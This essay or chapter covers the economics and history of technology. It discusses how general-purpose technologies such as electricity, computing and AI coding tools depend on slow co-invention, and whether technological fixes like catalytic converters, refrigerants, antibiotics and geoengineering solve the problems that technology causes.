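Even a perfect survey of inventors would leave out the needs that nobody has tried to meet. For a niche to be filled, somebody has to notice it, pay to fill it, and have a reasonable hope of getting the money back. Saying that one technology "calls forth" another obscures this by suggesting that niches fill themselves.

Economists have studied this problem most closely for *general-purpose technologies*, such as steam power, electricity and computing. Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, give the usual definition of such a technology: it is widely used, can keep improving, and makes innovation possible in the sectors that use it. They assume that demand's influence on invention is "neither simple nor automatic", even though we would expect complements to arrive most promptly for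 these technologies, because the market is large and many people are looking for uses.

### Why firms leave worthwhile improvements unmade

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg 1992; journal version 1995) sets out the standard model. One firm makes a general-purpose technology, such as a computer chip, and decides how much to spend on improving it. Firms in other sectors buy the chip and decide how much to spend on inventing products that use it.

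The two kinds of spending reinforce each other. Suppose a hearing-aid maker's revenue equals the quality of the chip multiplied by the quality of the hearing aid's design. Improving the design from 1 to 2 then adds 1 to revenue if the chip's quality is 1, but 3 if the chip's quality is 3. So a better chip gives the hearing-aid maker more reason to invent, and a better hearing aid sells more chips, which gives the chip maker more reason to invent. This is close to what Arthur describes, and on its own it would be a good reason to expect niches to fill quickly.

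Each firm considers only its own gain. Suppose an improvement to the chip costs 10 and is worth 6 to the chip maker and 3 to each of two firms that use the chip. The total value is 12, but the chip maker would lose 4, so it won't make the improvement. A hearing-aid maker may likewise reject a new design because part of the benefit would go to the chip maker. When one user buys more chips, it also helps the other by giving the chip maker more reason to improve the chip. No firm has a reason to take these effects into account, so all three invest too little.

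The firms could solve this by agreement. If each user paid 2.5 towards the improvement, the chip maker would spend 10 and receive 11, and each user would still be 0.5 better off. Two users may well agree to this, but among ten thousand users in fifty industries, most would prefer to let the others pay, and many wouldn't yet know what they would use the chip for.

Firms can also get stuck when no payment is necessary. Suppose the improved chip would earn its maker 11 if both users redesigned their products, but only 6 if neither did. A redesign costs each user 4, and brings in 7 with the improved chip but only 2 with the old one. If all three firms go ahead, the chip maker gains 1 and each user gains 3. But if each firm expects the others to wait, it does better to wait too. The same technology and needs could therefore lead to several inventions or none, depending on what the firms expect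 of each other.

The model doesn't measure how large the shortfall is in practice, and other forces encourage too much investment. Rivals racing for the same patent, for instance, may together spend more than the invention is worth. But the model does show that a need can be real, valuable and technically easy to meet, and still go unmet.

A government can sometimes get investment started, as Germany's did for solar power. A dominant supplier can also coordinate everyone's investments, but it may later prefer to keep them centred on its own products. Bresnahan and Yin think this happened with IBM's mainframes, the large central computers that ran payrolls, reservations and bank accounts. Many customers wanted an alternative, but they and software firms had built so much around IBM's system that a newcomer could not compete with it directly. Smaller computers developed in other markets, such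 as engineering, and only much later became good enough to compete for IBM's original customers.

### Co-invention and the slow retreat of the mainframe

By about 1990, client-server computing was a serious alternative to the mainframe. Each worker's personal computer (the client) handled tasks such as data entry, while a shared computer (the server) managed the database. Mainframe users had many complaints. For example, a manager who wanted to know which salespeople were responsible for a regional drop in sales often had to ask a specialist and wait a long time for the answer. The trade press predicted a rapid switch to client-server systems.

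Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, followed 12,545 American sites that had mainframes in 1989, nearly 60% of all such sites in the country. By the end of 1994, 7,515 of them (60%) had begun adding servers, or 42% on a stricter definition of a server, but only 1,857 (15%) had retired their last mainframe. Another 2,549 sites left the survey, and some of these may have retired their last mainframe without being counted. Total mainframe capacity was still growing, though more slowly than before.

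Bresnahan and Greenstein's explanation is *co-invention*, the inventing and reorganizing that users must do before they benefit from a general-purpose technology. Hardware made up only a fifth to a quarter of a typical computer centre's budget. The system also had a firm's procedures built into it, such as who could see which records and what each clerk did with them, so replacing it meant redesigning jobs. Many sites ran the old and new systems side by side until they trusted the new one.

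The order in which sites switched supports this explanation. The most complicated organizations switched last, though they had the most trouble with mainframes and should have gone first if the size of the benefit had decided the timing. Sites that mostly did scientific calculations moved early, as did industries full of engineers, such as oil and electronics. Banks, insurers and state governments were late. Where systems were complicated, a typical difference in the share of software that a site had written for itself went with a 10–15% longer wait before the first server, but at simple sites that share hardly mattered.

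The evidence gave less support to two popular explanations, that suppliers such as IBM had locked in their customers and that computer departments were obstructing change to protect their own position. Customers with close ties to a supplier, and departments with a lot of software written in-house, tended to start late. If someone had been successfully blocking the change, we would expect these groups to have been slower to finish as well, but neither clearly was.

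The evidence for co-invention is indirect because the survey recorded machines and programs, not reorganizations. The economist David Brownstone noted in a published comment that the conclusion depends on treating certain home-made software as a sign that computing is deeply embedded in an organization. That assumption seems reasonable, and Bresnahan and Greenstein's interviews with users supported it, but a direct measure would be better.

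Co-invention is slower than invention partly because an inventor can sell the same chip design or program tens of millions of times, while each bank has to work out its own new way of handling loans. Organizations can copy each other to some extent, but in this case those with the most to gain moved last, so there was little for the others to copy. Bresnahan and Greenstein conclude that invention "enables but does not direct its use", which is very close to Kauffman's view of the mainframe and the personal computer.

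The response was slowest where the need was greatest, which is a problem for anyone who expects demand from people or machines to bring a quick response. Arthur, who counts organizations as technologies, could reply that this reorganizing is more technology that the computer made necessary, but then nobody can buy some of the most important complements ready-made.

### Forty years between the power station and the productive factory

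Electricity's benefits took much longer to arrive. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London soon had generating stations, according to a History News Network article on the work of the economic historian Paul David. Yet in 1900 there was little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. Steam engines still provided around 80% of the power for factory machinery, according to Devine (1983), and electricity did not overtake them until about 1920.

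The benefits came in the following decade. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) compares manufacturing output with the labour and capital used to produce it. This measure of productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Growth was faster than in the previous decade in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the surge didn't come from just a few lucky inventions.

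Factories had been using electric motors well before then, but mostly in buildings designed for steam power. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them near the engine. When they first adopted electricity, they changed little besides the power source. In an arrangement called group drive, a motor turned a section of the old shafting and ran a group of machines.

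The large gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange the machines to follow the sequence of work, and could rearrange one department without stopping the others. By the end of the 1890s, alternating current had largely solved the problem of distribution, Hughes's reverse salient. Factories still lacked a new layout, which was worth little to a manufacturer whose building didn't suit it.

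Many owners had good reason to wait. Suppose an electric factory would save $20,000 a year in running costs but cost $300,000 to build. At 8% interest, the building costs $24,000 a year, so the owner of a serviceable steam factory should keep it. Somebody who needs a new factory anyway, and could build a steam one for $250,000, would pay only $4,000 a year more in interest for the electric one and should choose it. The niche stays open because filling it isn't yet worth the money, and it fills as old buildings wear out. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, by contrast, the firms would all be better off if they acted together.

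David and Wright also explain why the wait ended when it did, and much of their explanation has little to do with electrical engineering. State regulation replaced control by town governments, which allowed utilities to build large regional networks and attracted investors. The real price of power fell substantially from about 1914. The 1920s were a good time to raise money for new plant. The First World War, and then American legislation, ended mass immigration from Europe. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which encouraged employers to hire more carefully and keep their workers longer.

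So many things changed at once that it is hard to say how much of the surge was due to electricity. Henry Ford's assembly methods, for example, were spreading in the same years. David and Wright find that industries that electrified more also got more output from each dollar of capital, which suggests that electricity played a substantial role. But even with the same motors, the gains would probably have been smaller or later if immigration had continued or if towns had kept control of the utilities.

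### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay in statistics like these may come from how we measure productivity. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity figures. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that such a gap is normal in the early years of a general-purpose technology, because firms are building things that statisticians don't count.

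Suppose a firm uses labour and equipment worth 100 to produce goods worth 100. It then buys computers and diverts a tenth of its effort to retraining staff and writing new procedures. It now produces goods worth 90, plus training and procedures worth 10. The firm is as productive as before, but statisticians count all its inputs and only the goods as output, so measured productivity falls by 10%.

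A few years later, the new procedures enable the firm to make goods worth 115 with the same labour and equipment. Measured productivity is now 15% above where it began. This is too high, because the firm also uses the training and procedures, an input that the statistics leave out. If that input is worth 10 a year, the firm's inputs are worth 110, and the true gain is about 5%. On a graph, the error dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J. It disappears in the long run if investment settles at a steady rate.

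Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the missing assets from share prices. If investors value a firm at much more than its buildings and machines would cost to replace, part of the difference may be the value of its training and procedures. With this adjustment for computer hardware and software, they put American productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. This implies the official figures missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year between those dates. The effect of AI was small at the time, but growing.

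The method relies heavily on investors' valuations, which also reflect monopoly power and are sometimes too optimistic. Still, the J-curve is a useful warning against reading flat productivity as proof that nobody is filling the niches, because people may be filling them at great expense. But a technology that never pays off would produce the same early dip, so we can't tell from the dip whether a rise will follow.

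### AI writes more code, but software releases rise much less

Programming is a good place to look for the complements of AI, because many programmers publish their work, where researchers can count it. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covers more than 30 million contributions by 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States, but this raised developers' output by only 3.6%.

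Newer tools have increased the amount of code much more. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and compared users of AI tools with similar developers who didn't use them. Commits (saved batches of changes to code) rose by 40% with tools that complete a line as the programmer types. The cumulative increase reached 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work alone.

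Finished software increased far less. The same developers started 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's account of the study from September 2026. More new apps reached the big app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

Demirer and colleagues blame the human steps in the process. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and get it to users, and a chain of tasks moves at the speed of its slowest links. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, a low figure, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula shows what this implies. If *A* is the work that AI speeds up, *H* is the rest, and both start at 1 and matter equally,

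output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the power of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Raising *A* by 180%, to 2.8, raises output by 24%. Even an unlimited increase in *A* would raise it by only 26%. (The equal weights are a guess, and this is an illustration and not the study's own calculation, but 24% is not far from the 30% rise in releases.)

The formula also shows the complementarity in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model. Before the AI tools, doubling *H* would have raised output by 21%. With *A* at 2.8, doubling *H* raises it by 83%. A firm therefore gains far more than before from improving how people plan, check and release software. But the larger reward doesn't guarantee that any firm will find a way to do so, and one that does may have a hard time selling it to others.

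Projects that already used AI may have less to gain from another tool. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), projects whose first AI tool was an agent made 36% more commits after adopting it. Projects that had previously used AI-assisted editors made 3% more, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The code became more complicated in both groups, by 35% and 43%, so some of the extra output will probably create more work later.

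Some complements have arrived quickly. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts about 1.1 million public files on GitHub named AGENTS.md and another 870,000 named CLAUDE.md, which hold instructions for coding agents. Developers wrote most of these for their own projects, so they are a small but clear case of co-invention. After agents arrived in February 2025, growth in new software packages rose to 23% on the main Python registry and to 123% on the registry for the Rust language. According to the paper, this doesn't establish how much usable software people gained, or that agents caused the increase.

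Releases and downloads may also miss part of the benefit, because people increasingly build software for their own use and never publish it. Demirer and colleagues finished their paper only about fifteen months after coding agents arrived, whereas factories had decades to adapt to electric motors. An instruction file takes an afternoon to write, but reorganizing an insurance company around AI is closer to the problem that kept mainframes running, and commit counts measure almost none of that progress.

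### How waiting changes the chain of inventions

The earlier model of yearly inventions assumed that each follow-up takes one year. A longer wait has quite different effects depending on whether the branching ratio is below or above 1.

If each invention leads to fewer than one other on average, a longer wait between them mostly delays invention. Human wants keep starting new chains, so the yearly total eventually settles at the same level, or at a lower one if some niches close in the meantime, as the niche for a better steam-factory shaft presumably did. If each invention leads to more than one other, the wait determines how fast invention grows. When each leads to 1.5 others a year later, the number of inventions grows by 50% a year. When the others take thirty years to appear, it grows by about 1.4% a year, which is slower than most economies have grown since the Second World War.

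Even if technology opened enough niches to keep invention going without new human wants, invention wouldn't necessarily be fast. The pace would depend on how long people took to fill each niche. The niche for factories designed around electric power stayed open for about forty years, and regulators, investors and a shortage of workers strongly affected when people filled it. The wait for client-server computing was shorter, though still years, and depended more on programmers' skills and on how much of an organization had to change.

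## Whether problems caused by technology have to be solved by more technology

Electric motors created a need for new factories, because manufacturers couldn't get the full benefit of the motors in old ones. Technologies also create needs by doing harm, as cars do when their exhaust pollutes the air. Ellul held that only more technique can treat the problems that technique causes. If so, every harmful technology guarantees work for later inventors, and any harm their inventions do guarantees more work.

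Ellul and Arthur define technology broadly enough to include rules and organizations as well as machines, so by their definitions nearly any response to a problem counts as more technology. The claim is only worth testing if "technology" means a device, a substance or a production process, so that a ban or a speed limit counts as a different kind of response.

### Weinberg's case for the technological fix

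A *technological fix* is a technical remedy for a problem that people could also address by changing behaviour, rules or institutions. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) dates the term to 1965. Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a large American nuclear research centre, meant it as praise.

Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, argued that a social problem exists because many people separately behave in ways that harm society. Solving it directly means persuading all of them, often to give up something now for a benefit later, whereas a technical remedy requires far fewer decisions. He borrowed one example from the safety campaigner Ralph Nader, who thought safer cars would reduce deaths faster than teaching people to drive carefully. The United States had over 110 million licensed drivers in 1970 but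 only four large carmakers.

Weinberg's predictions had mixed results. He thought the intra-uterine device would make birth control much easier in India, because a woman had to agree to it only once. But insertions there peaked in 1966–67 and then fell, as women suffered bleeding and got little follow-up care. He also expected nuclear-powered desalination to supply farms with water for under ten cents per thousand gallons, about a dollar in today's money. Israel's cheapest plants now come fairly close, at around $1.50, though they use membranes and not reactors. Los Angeles, in the dry region he had most in mind, uses less water than it did in 1970 despite having a million more people. It did this with efficient toilets and showers, higher prices and limits on watering lawns.

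Weinberg conceded that fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold only until something disturbs them, and that they often replace one social problem with another. His example was the peace that the hydrogen bomb had imposed, which he hoped to steady with civil defence, another technical remedy. He concluded that technology would never replace social engineering but could buy time for it. This is a much weaker claim than Ellul's, because Weinberg thought technical remedies were often easier but never argued that they were the only ones.

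He also doubted that Americans would have worried so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not already been available as the solution. In that case the solution helped to create the sense of need, which complicates any count of needs.

### Vaccines and reading lessons

Some problems yield to technical remedies much more easily than others. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who study science policy and the economics of innovation, offered three rules for telling them apart in *Nature* in 2008. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarizes them:

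1. The technology itself must contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to help when it improves a standard technical core that already exists.

Vaccination meets all three. A vaccine does nearly the same thing in every arm, even in a badly run health system. People can see whether a disease has declined, and researchers have been improving the same basic method for over two centuries. Teaching children to read meets none of them, according to Sarewitz and Nelson, because results depend heavily on the teacher and the school, and no method has won lasting acceptance. (That is somewhat too gloomy. Trials have found that systematic phonics works better on average than the alternatives, but teachers still have to learn to do it well.)

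Vaccines also reveal a gap in Weinberg's argument. They work extremely well, but nearly every child's parents have to agree to them, and a technological fix is supposed to avoid that kind of mass persuasion. Measles stops spreading only when about 95% of people are immune. Vaccination rates among American children have slipped below that level, and the country had more than 2,000 cases in 2025, the most since 1992. Sarewitz and Nelson thought that opposition had not held back the long-term progress of vaccines. That is still true of the technology itself, but opposition has begun to limit its use.

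A successful fix can also draw money and attention away from other remedies. In *The Dangerous Appeal of Tech*, Jasanoff (2021) contrasts the US government's subsidies to vaccine makers with decades of underinvestment in nursing homes and elder care.

### Cleaner exhaust and unleaded petrol

The catalytic converter is a good example of a device made to fix a problem caused by another. Eugene Houdry had invented a refining process that made petrol easier to produce. In the 1950s, after realizing that cars were polluting the air in Los Angeles, he developed a basic converter. Carmakers did not adopt it, and the government accused them of conspiring for years to keep such equipment off the market, as Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* recounts.

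The Clean Air Act of 1970 can explain why the industry changed its mind, but the smog can't, because it was there all along. The Act required a 90% cut in pollution from new cars by 1975, although no manufacturer had a device ready to achieve it. Ford warned that it might have to stop making cars. Congress eventually extended the deadline to 1981, but California kept to a tougher timetable, and its market was too large for carmakers to ignore. Houdry invented the converter in response to the harm, but it was the law that gave everyone else a reason to finish it.

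The history of American car pollution is strong evidence for Weinberg's argument. New cars emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Accomplishments and Successes of Reducing Air Pollution from Transportation*. Americans now drive roughly three times as far in total as they did then. If every car were new, total emissions would be about 3% of the 1970 level, whereas halving driving in 1970 would have left 50%. The agency also tried to change how people travelled. In 1973 it introduced bus lanes, carpool lanes and parking restrictions in several big cities, according to EPA's *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change*. Drivers and city governments objected, and Congress soon barred the agency from imposing parking charges.

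The converter then needed other technologies to keep it working efficiently, and by 1981 most new cars had oxygen sensors and computers to do this. The converter also turned carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, which is much safer to breathe but warms the climate.

Above all, as in Sweden, the converter needed unleaded petrol. Refiners had been adding lead since the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. In 1973 the EPA also confirmed that lead from exhaust directly threatened health. Regulators therefore had both a technical and a medical reason to remove lead. The EPA cut the permitted amount by 90% from 1986 and banned lead in petrol from 1996. Lead in the air fell by 94% between 1980 and 1999, and the average amount in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

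Refiners still had to prevent knocking, which they mostly did by using existing refining methods more intensively. Carmakers helped by designing engines less prone to it. Some refiners also added a chemical called MTBE, but it leaked from storage tanks into groundwater, and many states later banned it.

### Refrigerants after the Montreal Protocol

Refrigerants come closest to the endless chain that Ellul described. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced the poisonous gases used in early refrigerators, such as sulphur dioxide. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Countries agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Manufacturers turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to the ozone layer, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none.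 But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali to cut those too. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the Kigali agreement will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. Some of the newest refrigerants break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water for a very long time, so the chain may continue.

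The refrigerators worked well, so the need for each replacement came from people's response to the harm. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s. It largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, even though the scientific case against CFCs remained. It started again in 1986, when regulation seemed likely.

The policy has worked very well by its own standards. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066. Single years are a poor guide to the trend. At its worst, the 2025 ozone hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole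 was the largest in a decade, as ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports, though long-term recovery is still on track.

Making the substitutes causes some of the remaining damage. The treaty lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for HFCs and other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. According to 2026 research described by the trade news site Refindustry, the leakage is typically 3.6% of production. The use of these chemicals as raw materials grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. The ozone layer in the middle latitudes will recover in 2073 if nothing changes, or in 2066 if factories cut the leakage to 0.5%. Better seals and monitoring, which are also technology, would help, but a seven-year delay is a small problem compared with the one the treaty solved.

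### A speed limit

Changing a rule can work much faster than changing a machine. In January 1974 the United States set a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel during the oil embargo. Road deaths fell 16%, from about 54,000 in 1973 to about 45,000 in 1974. Some of the drop came from people driving less, but a National Research Council review ten years later credited slower and steadier driving with 3,000 to 5,000 of the lives saved in 1974.

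This required no invention, but the limit depended on millions of drivers to keep obeying it, and many didn't. Truckers bought two-way radios to warn each other about the police, and other drivers bought radar detectors, so the rule created a market for technology that helped people break it. Congress let states raise the limit on some roads in 1987 and repealed the national limit in 1995. Weinberg was right that such remedies are hard to sustain, but that doesn't make them unavailable, and one that saves thousands of lives in its first year is worth having even if it doesn't last.

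### Resistance to antibiotics and pesticides

Antibiotics and pesticides lose their effectiveness through use. An antibiotic kills vulnerable bacteria and leaves more room for any resistant ones. Doctors began using methicillin around 1960 against infections that penicillin no longer cured, and by 1961 some bacteria were resistant to it. Farmers have had the same problem with weeds. In 1996, American seed companies introduced crops that could survive the weedkiller glyphosate. After glyphosate-resistant weeds spread, the companies sold crops that could also survive an older weedkiller, dicamba. By 2020, scientists in Tennessee had confirmed a weed that resisted dicamba too.

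Resistance to antibiotics and pesticides is now very common. The World Health Organization reported in October 2025 that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant to antibiotics in 2023. A large international research group estimated that resistant infections directly caused about 1.14 million deaths in 2021. International databases list more than 600 species of insects and related pests that resist at least one pesticide, and more than 270 species of weeds that resist a herbicide.

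The spread of resistance depends heavily on how often farmers spray. Suppose there is one resistant insect for every million ordinary ones. Each spraying kills 90% of the ordinary insects and none of the resistant ones, but resistant insects have 20% fewer offspring. The ratio of resistant to ordinary insects is then multiplied by 10 × 0.8 = 8 in a generation with spraying, and by 0.8 in a generation without it.

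| How often farmers spray | When resistant insects first outnumber ordinary ones |
|---|---|
| Every generation | After 7 generations |
| One generation in five | After about 50 generations |
| One generation in eleven | Never |

The "never" holds only if resistant insects have fewer offspring than other insects when neither is sprayed. If they had just as many, spraying less often would delay the problem but could not prevent or reverse it.

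Cutting antibiotic use has reduced resistance in some cases but not in others. In 1995 Denmark banned avoparcin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster and that is closely related to vancomycin, an important hospital drug. Among the gut bacteria that researchers monitored in chickens, the share resistant to this family of drugs fell from 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000. In pigs it stayed at about 20% until farmers also gave up a second antibiotic, because the same bacteria tended to resist both. Finnish doctors cut their use of erythromycin and related drugs by about 40% in the early 1990s, and resistance in the bacteria that cause strep throat fell from 16.5% to 8.6% by 1996. But when British doctors almost stopped prescribing sulphonamides in the 1990s, resistance to them in *E. coli* at a London hospital rose from 40% to 46%.

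Antibiotic resistance is therefore the best example in support of the claim that problems caused by technology need more technology. As long as people want to cure infections, they will probably need new drugs eventually, but how many they need depends partly on how carefully they use the ones they have. If careful use makes a drug last thirty years instead of ten, they need one new drug in the time they would have needed three. Antibiotics could be used much more carefully, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that more than a quarter of antibiotic prescriptions outside American hospitals are unnecessary.

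A need for new technology also doesn't guarantee that someone will invent it. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the next year. Doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve, which helps keep the drugs effective but leaves their makers with few sales.

### When people can withdraw a technology without replacing it

Someone who agrees with Ellul could object that even withdrawing a technology creates a need for another one, as lead and CFCs both did. The record is more varied than that:

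| What people withdrew | What they used instead | Was new technology needed? |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs in most American aerosol cans, 1978 | Butane and similar gases, pumps, roll-ons | Hardly any |
| CFCs in refrigerators, 1990s | HFCs in many countries, isobutane in others | Yes for HFCs, much less for isobutane |
| Lead in petrol | More intensive refining, other additives | Some |
| Avoparcin in Danish chicken feed, 1995 | Nothing | No |
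| 57 insecticides on Indonesian rice, 1986 | Spiders and other predators, a few narrower insecticides | Very little |

Much of the first cut in American CFC use required no chemical breakthrough, because aerosols had accounted for about half of that use. Refrigerators were harder, because they still needed a refrigerant. Replacing CFCs with HFCs required new manufacturing processes and lubricants. But in 1993 German manufacturers showed that isobutane also worked well in the small, sealed quantities that a household refrigerator needs. Isobutane belongs to a family of gases that engineers had used for cooling before CFCs.

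The insecticides in Indonesia had been making the problem worse. They killed the spiders that eat the brown planthopper, the main pest of rice, while the planthopper became resistant. After the ban, insecticide use fell by more than half within a few years and harvests kept increasing. In Denmark, chickens grew about as well without antibiotics in their feed. Young pigs had more diarrhoea, and vets treated more of them, but total antibiotic use on farms still fell by 54% between 1994 and 2001.

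People need a new substitute when they still want what the old technology did and nothing older does it well enough. They can just stop using the old technology if it did little good or if a familiar alternative costs only slightly more.

### Removing carbon or reflecting sunlight

Climate change is hard to solve just by giving up the technology that caused it, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. If everyone stopped burning fossil fuels, temperatures would roughly level off but stay above their earlier level for many centuries. Lowering them sooner would require removing carbon dioxide from the air or reflecting sunlight. Plants can remove some of the carbon dioxide, but the larger proposals depend on technology.

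IRGC, a Swiss centre for the study of risk, argues in *Ensuring the environmental sustainability of emerging technologies for carbon dioxide removal* (2022) that removal will probably be critical for stabilizing and then reducing the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, but that it can't be done without creating some risks elsewhere. Critics doubt that it can be done on the necessary scale. Romm (2023), in *Why direct air carbon capture and storage (DACCS) is not scalable*, attacks the plan to pull carbon dioxide from the air with machines and bury it, and calls "net zero" a dangerous myth. *Carbon Removal Is No Quick Fix*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that most official scenarios for meeting climate targets rely on thousands of power stations that burn plants and bury the carbon, a technology still at an early stage.

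The critics have the stronger case for the near future. The world emits greenhouse gases equivalent to about 50 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year. The largest air-capture plant, in Texas, has a planned capacity of 500,000 tons a year, so removing even one billion tons a year would take 2,000 plants of that size. At a typical 2,000 kilowatt-hours of heat and electricity per ton, they would use energy equal to nearly half of America's electricity generation. Air capture also has no natural customer, because the benefit of each ton removed is spread over the whole world. The United States offers a tax credit of up to $180 a ton, which is well below what most current plants cost to run.

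Sarewitz and Nelson thought air capture was more promising than low-carbon energy and, as Hill notes in *Three rules for technological fixes*, wanted research to concentrate on it. Their advice has looked poor so far, because the price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the following decade while air capture remained tiny. Solar panels already had a standard technical core to improve, so Sarewitz and Nelson's own third rule could have supported solar research instead.

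Reflecting sunlight would be much faster. In 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo put about 15 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, forming a haze that cooled the planet by around half a degree for a year or two. Aircraft could do something similar. Supporters of research make Weinberg's argument that the method might gain time, and say that governments should understand it before somebody is tempted to use it in an emergency. In 2025 a British government agency, ARIA, committed £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. Opponents fear that the prospect of a cheap remedy will weaken efforts to cut emissions. They also point out that changes in rainfall could harm some countries while benefiting others, and that there is no accepted way to settle disputes. Florida banned the practice in 2025. In September of that year Martin Siegert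 and colleagues examined five proposals for cooling or protecting the polar regions, including this one, and judged that none was feasible and safe enough to pursue.

Reflecting sunlight does poorly on Sarewitz and Nelson's first two rules. It leaves the carbon dioxide in place, so the oceans keep getting more acidic, and after any drought or flood people would argue about whether the haze had caused it. It might also interfere with an earlier remedy, because sulphate particles help the chlorine from old CFCs destroy ozone. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) covers this effect alongside its usual subjects, refrigerants and the ozone hole.

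Particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Britain's Royal Society warned in November 2025 that if a large programme stopped suddenly while greenhouse gas levels were still high, temperatures could rise by 1–2°C within a couple of decades. The flights would therefore have to continue until carbon dioxide levels had fallen, which could take centuries unless people also learned to remove the gas cheaply.

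## Whether societies can give up a technology once they depend on it

People who cooled the planet with reflecting particles could not safely stop while carbon dioxide levels were still high. Most technologies are easier to give up, but Ellul thought that technical change within a civilization is always irreversible. If he was wrong and a society could easily give up a technology, it would also be rid of the refineries and power stations that came with it, because the needs a technology creates last only as long as people keep using it.

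A *ratchet* is a process that moves forward more easily than back, because each step makes the earlier state harder to restore. Technology could work like this for several reasons, some much harder to overcome than others.

### Why going back can cost more than going forward

Population and output can grow until they depend on a technology. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated how much woodland England would have needed to replace the energy from its coal with firewood. In 1750 it would have taken 13% of the country's land, in 1800 about 35%, and in 1850 about 150%. A government could have banned coal in 1750 with some hardship, but by 1850 England did not have enough land to replace it with firewood.

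Sri Lanka tried a sudden retreat in 2021, when its government banned imports of synthetic fertilizer. The next main rice harvest was more than a third smaller than the one a year earlier, and the government dropped most of the ban after about seven months. Sri Lankans had grown rice without synthetic fertilizer for most of their history, but in the 1880s the island had only about an eighth of its present population. (A gradual change would surely have gone better, so some of the damage came from haste.)

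Old skills and equipment also decay. In the 2000s American weapons engineers needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, last made in the 1980s. Records of the process were sparse, and nearly everyone who knew it had retired or left. Relearning how to make the material cost tens of millions of dollars.

A technology also becomes harder to give up as people build other technologies on top of it. The American armed forces developed GPS for navigation, but phone networks, banks and power grids now use its signals to keep time. A 2019 study for the US standards institute estimated that an outage would cost the country about $1 billion a day. Suppose a technology is worth 10 a year to its users and does harm worth 12, and that every year people build something worth another 1 on top of it. Giving it up at the start would gain 2 a year, but giving it up after ten years would lose 8 a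 year, even though the harm hasn't changed. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, argued in 1980 that people don't know enough about a technology's harms while it is easy to change, and that by the time they do, changing it is expensive.

Finally, when a society gives up a technology, its rivals gain, as in Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition. This is probably the hardest obstacle to plan around. A patient government can phase out a fertilizer, pay a few people to keep an old skill alive, or give the phone network another clock. But it can't remove its rivals, so it needs them to agree to give up the technology too.

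### Scarcity and added parts

In *Poverty and Progress* (1973), Richard Wilkinson argued that scarcity is the main cause of technological change. In his account, people are mostly content with their techniques until population outgrows resources. They then adopt methods they had avoided because they took more work or gave worse results. The English turned to coal as firewood became expensive, although coal smoke was filthy and spoiled glass, malt and iron, so manufacturers had to redesign their kilns and furnaces. Deeper mines needed pumps, and moving so much coal required canals and later railways.

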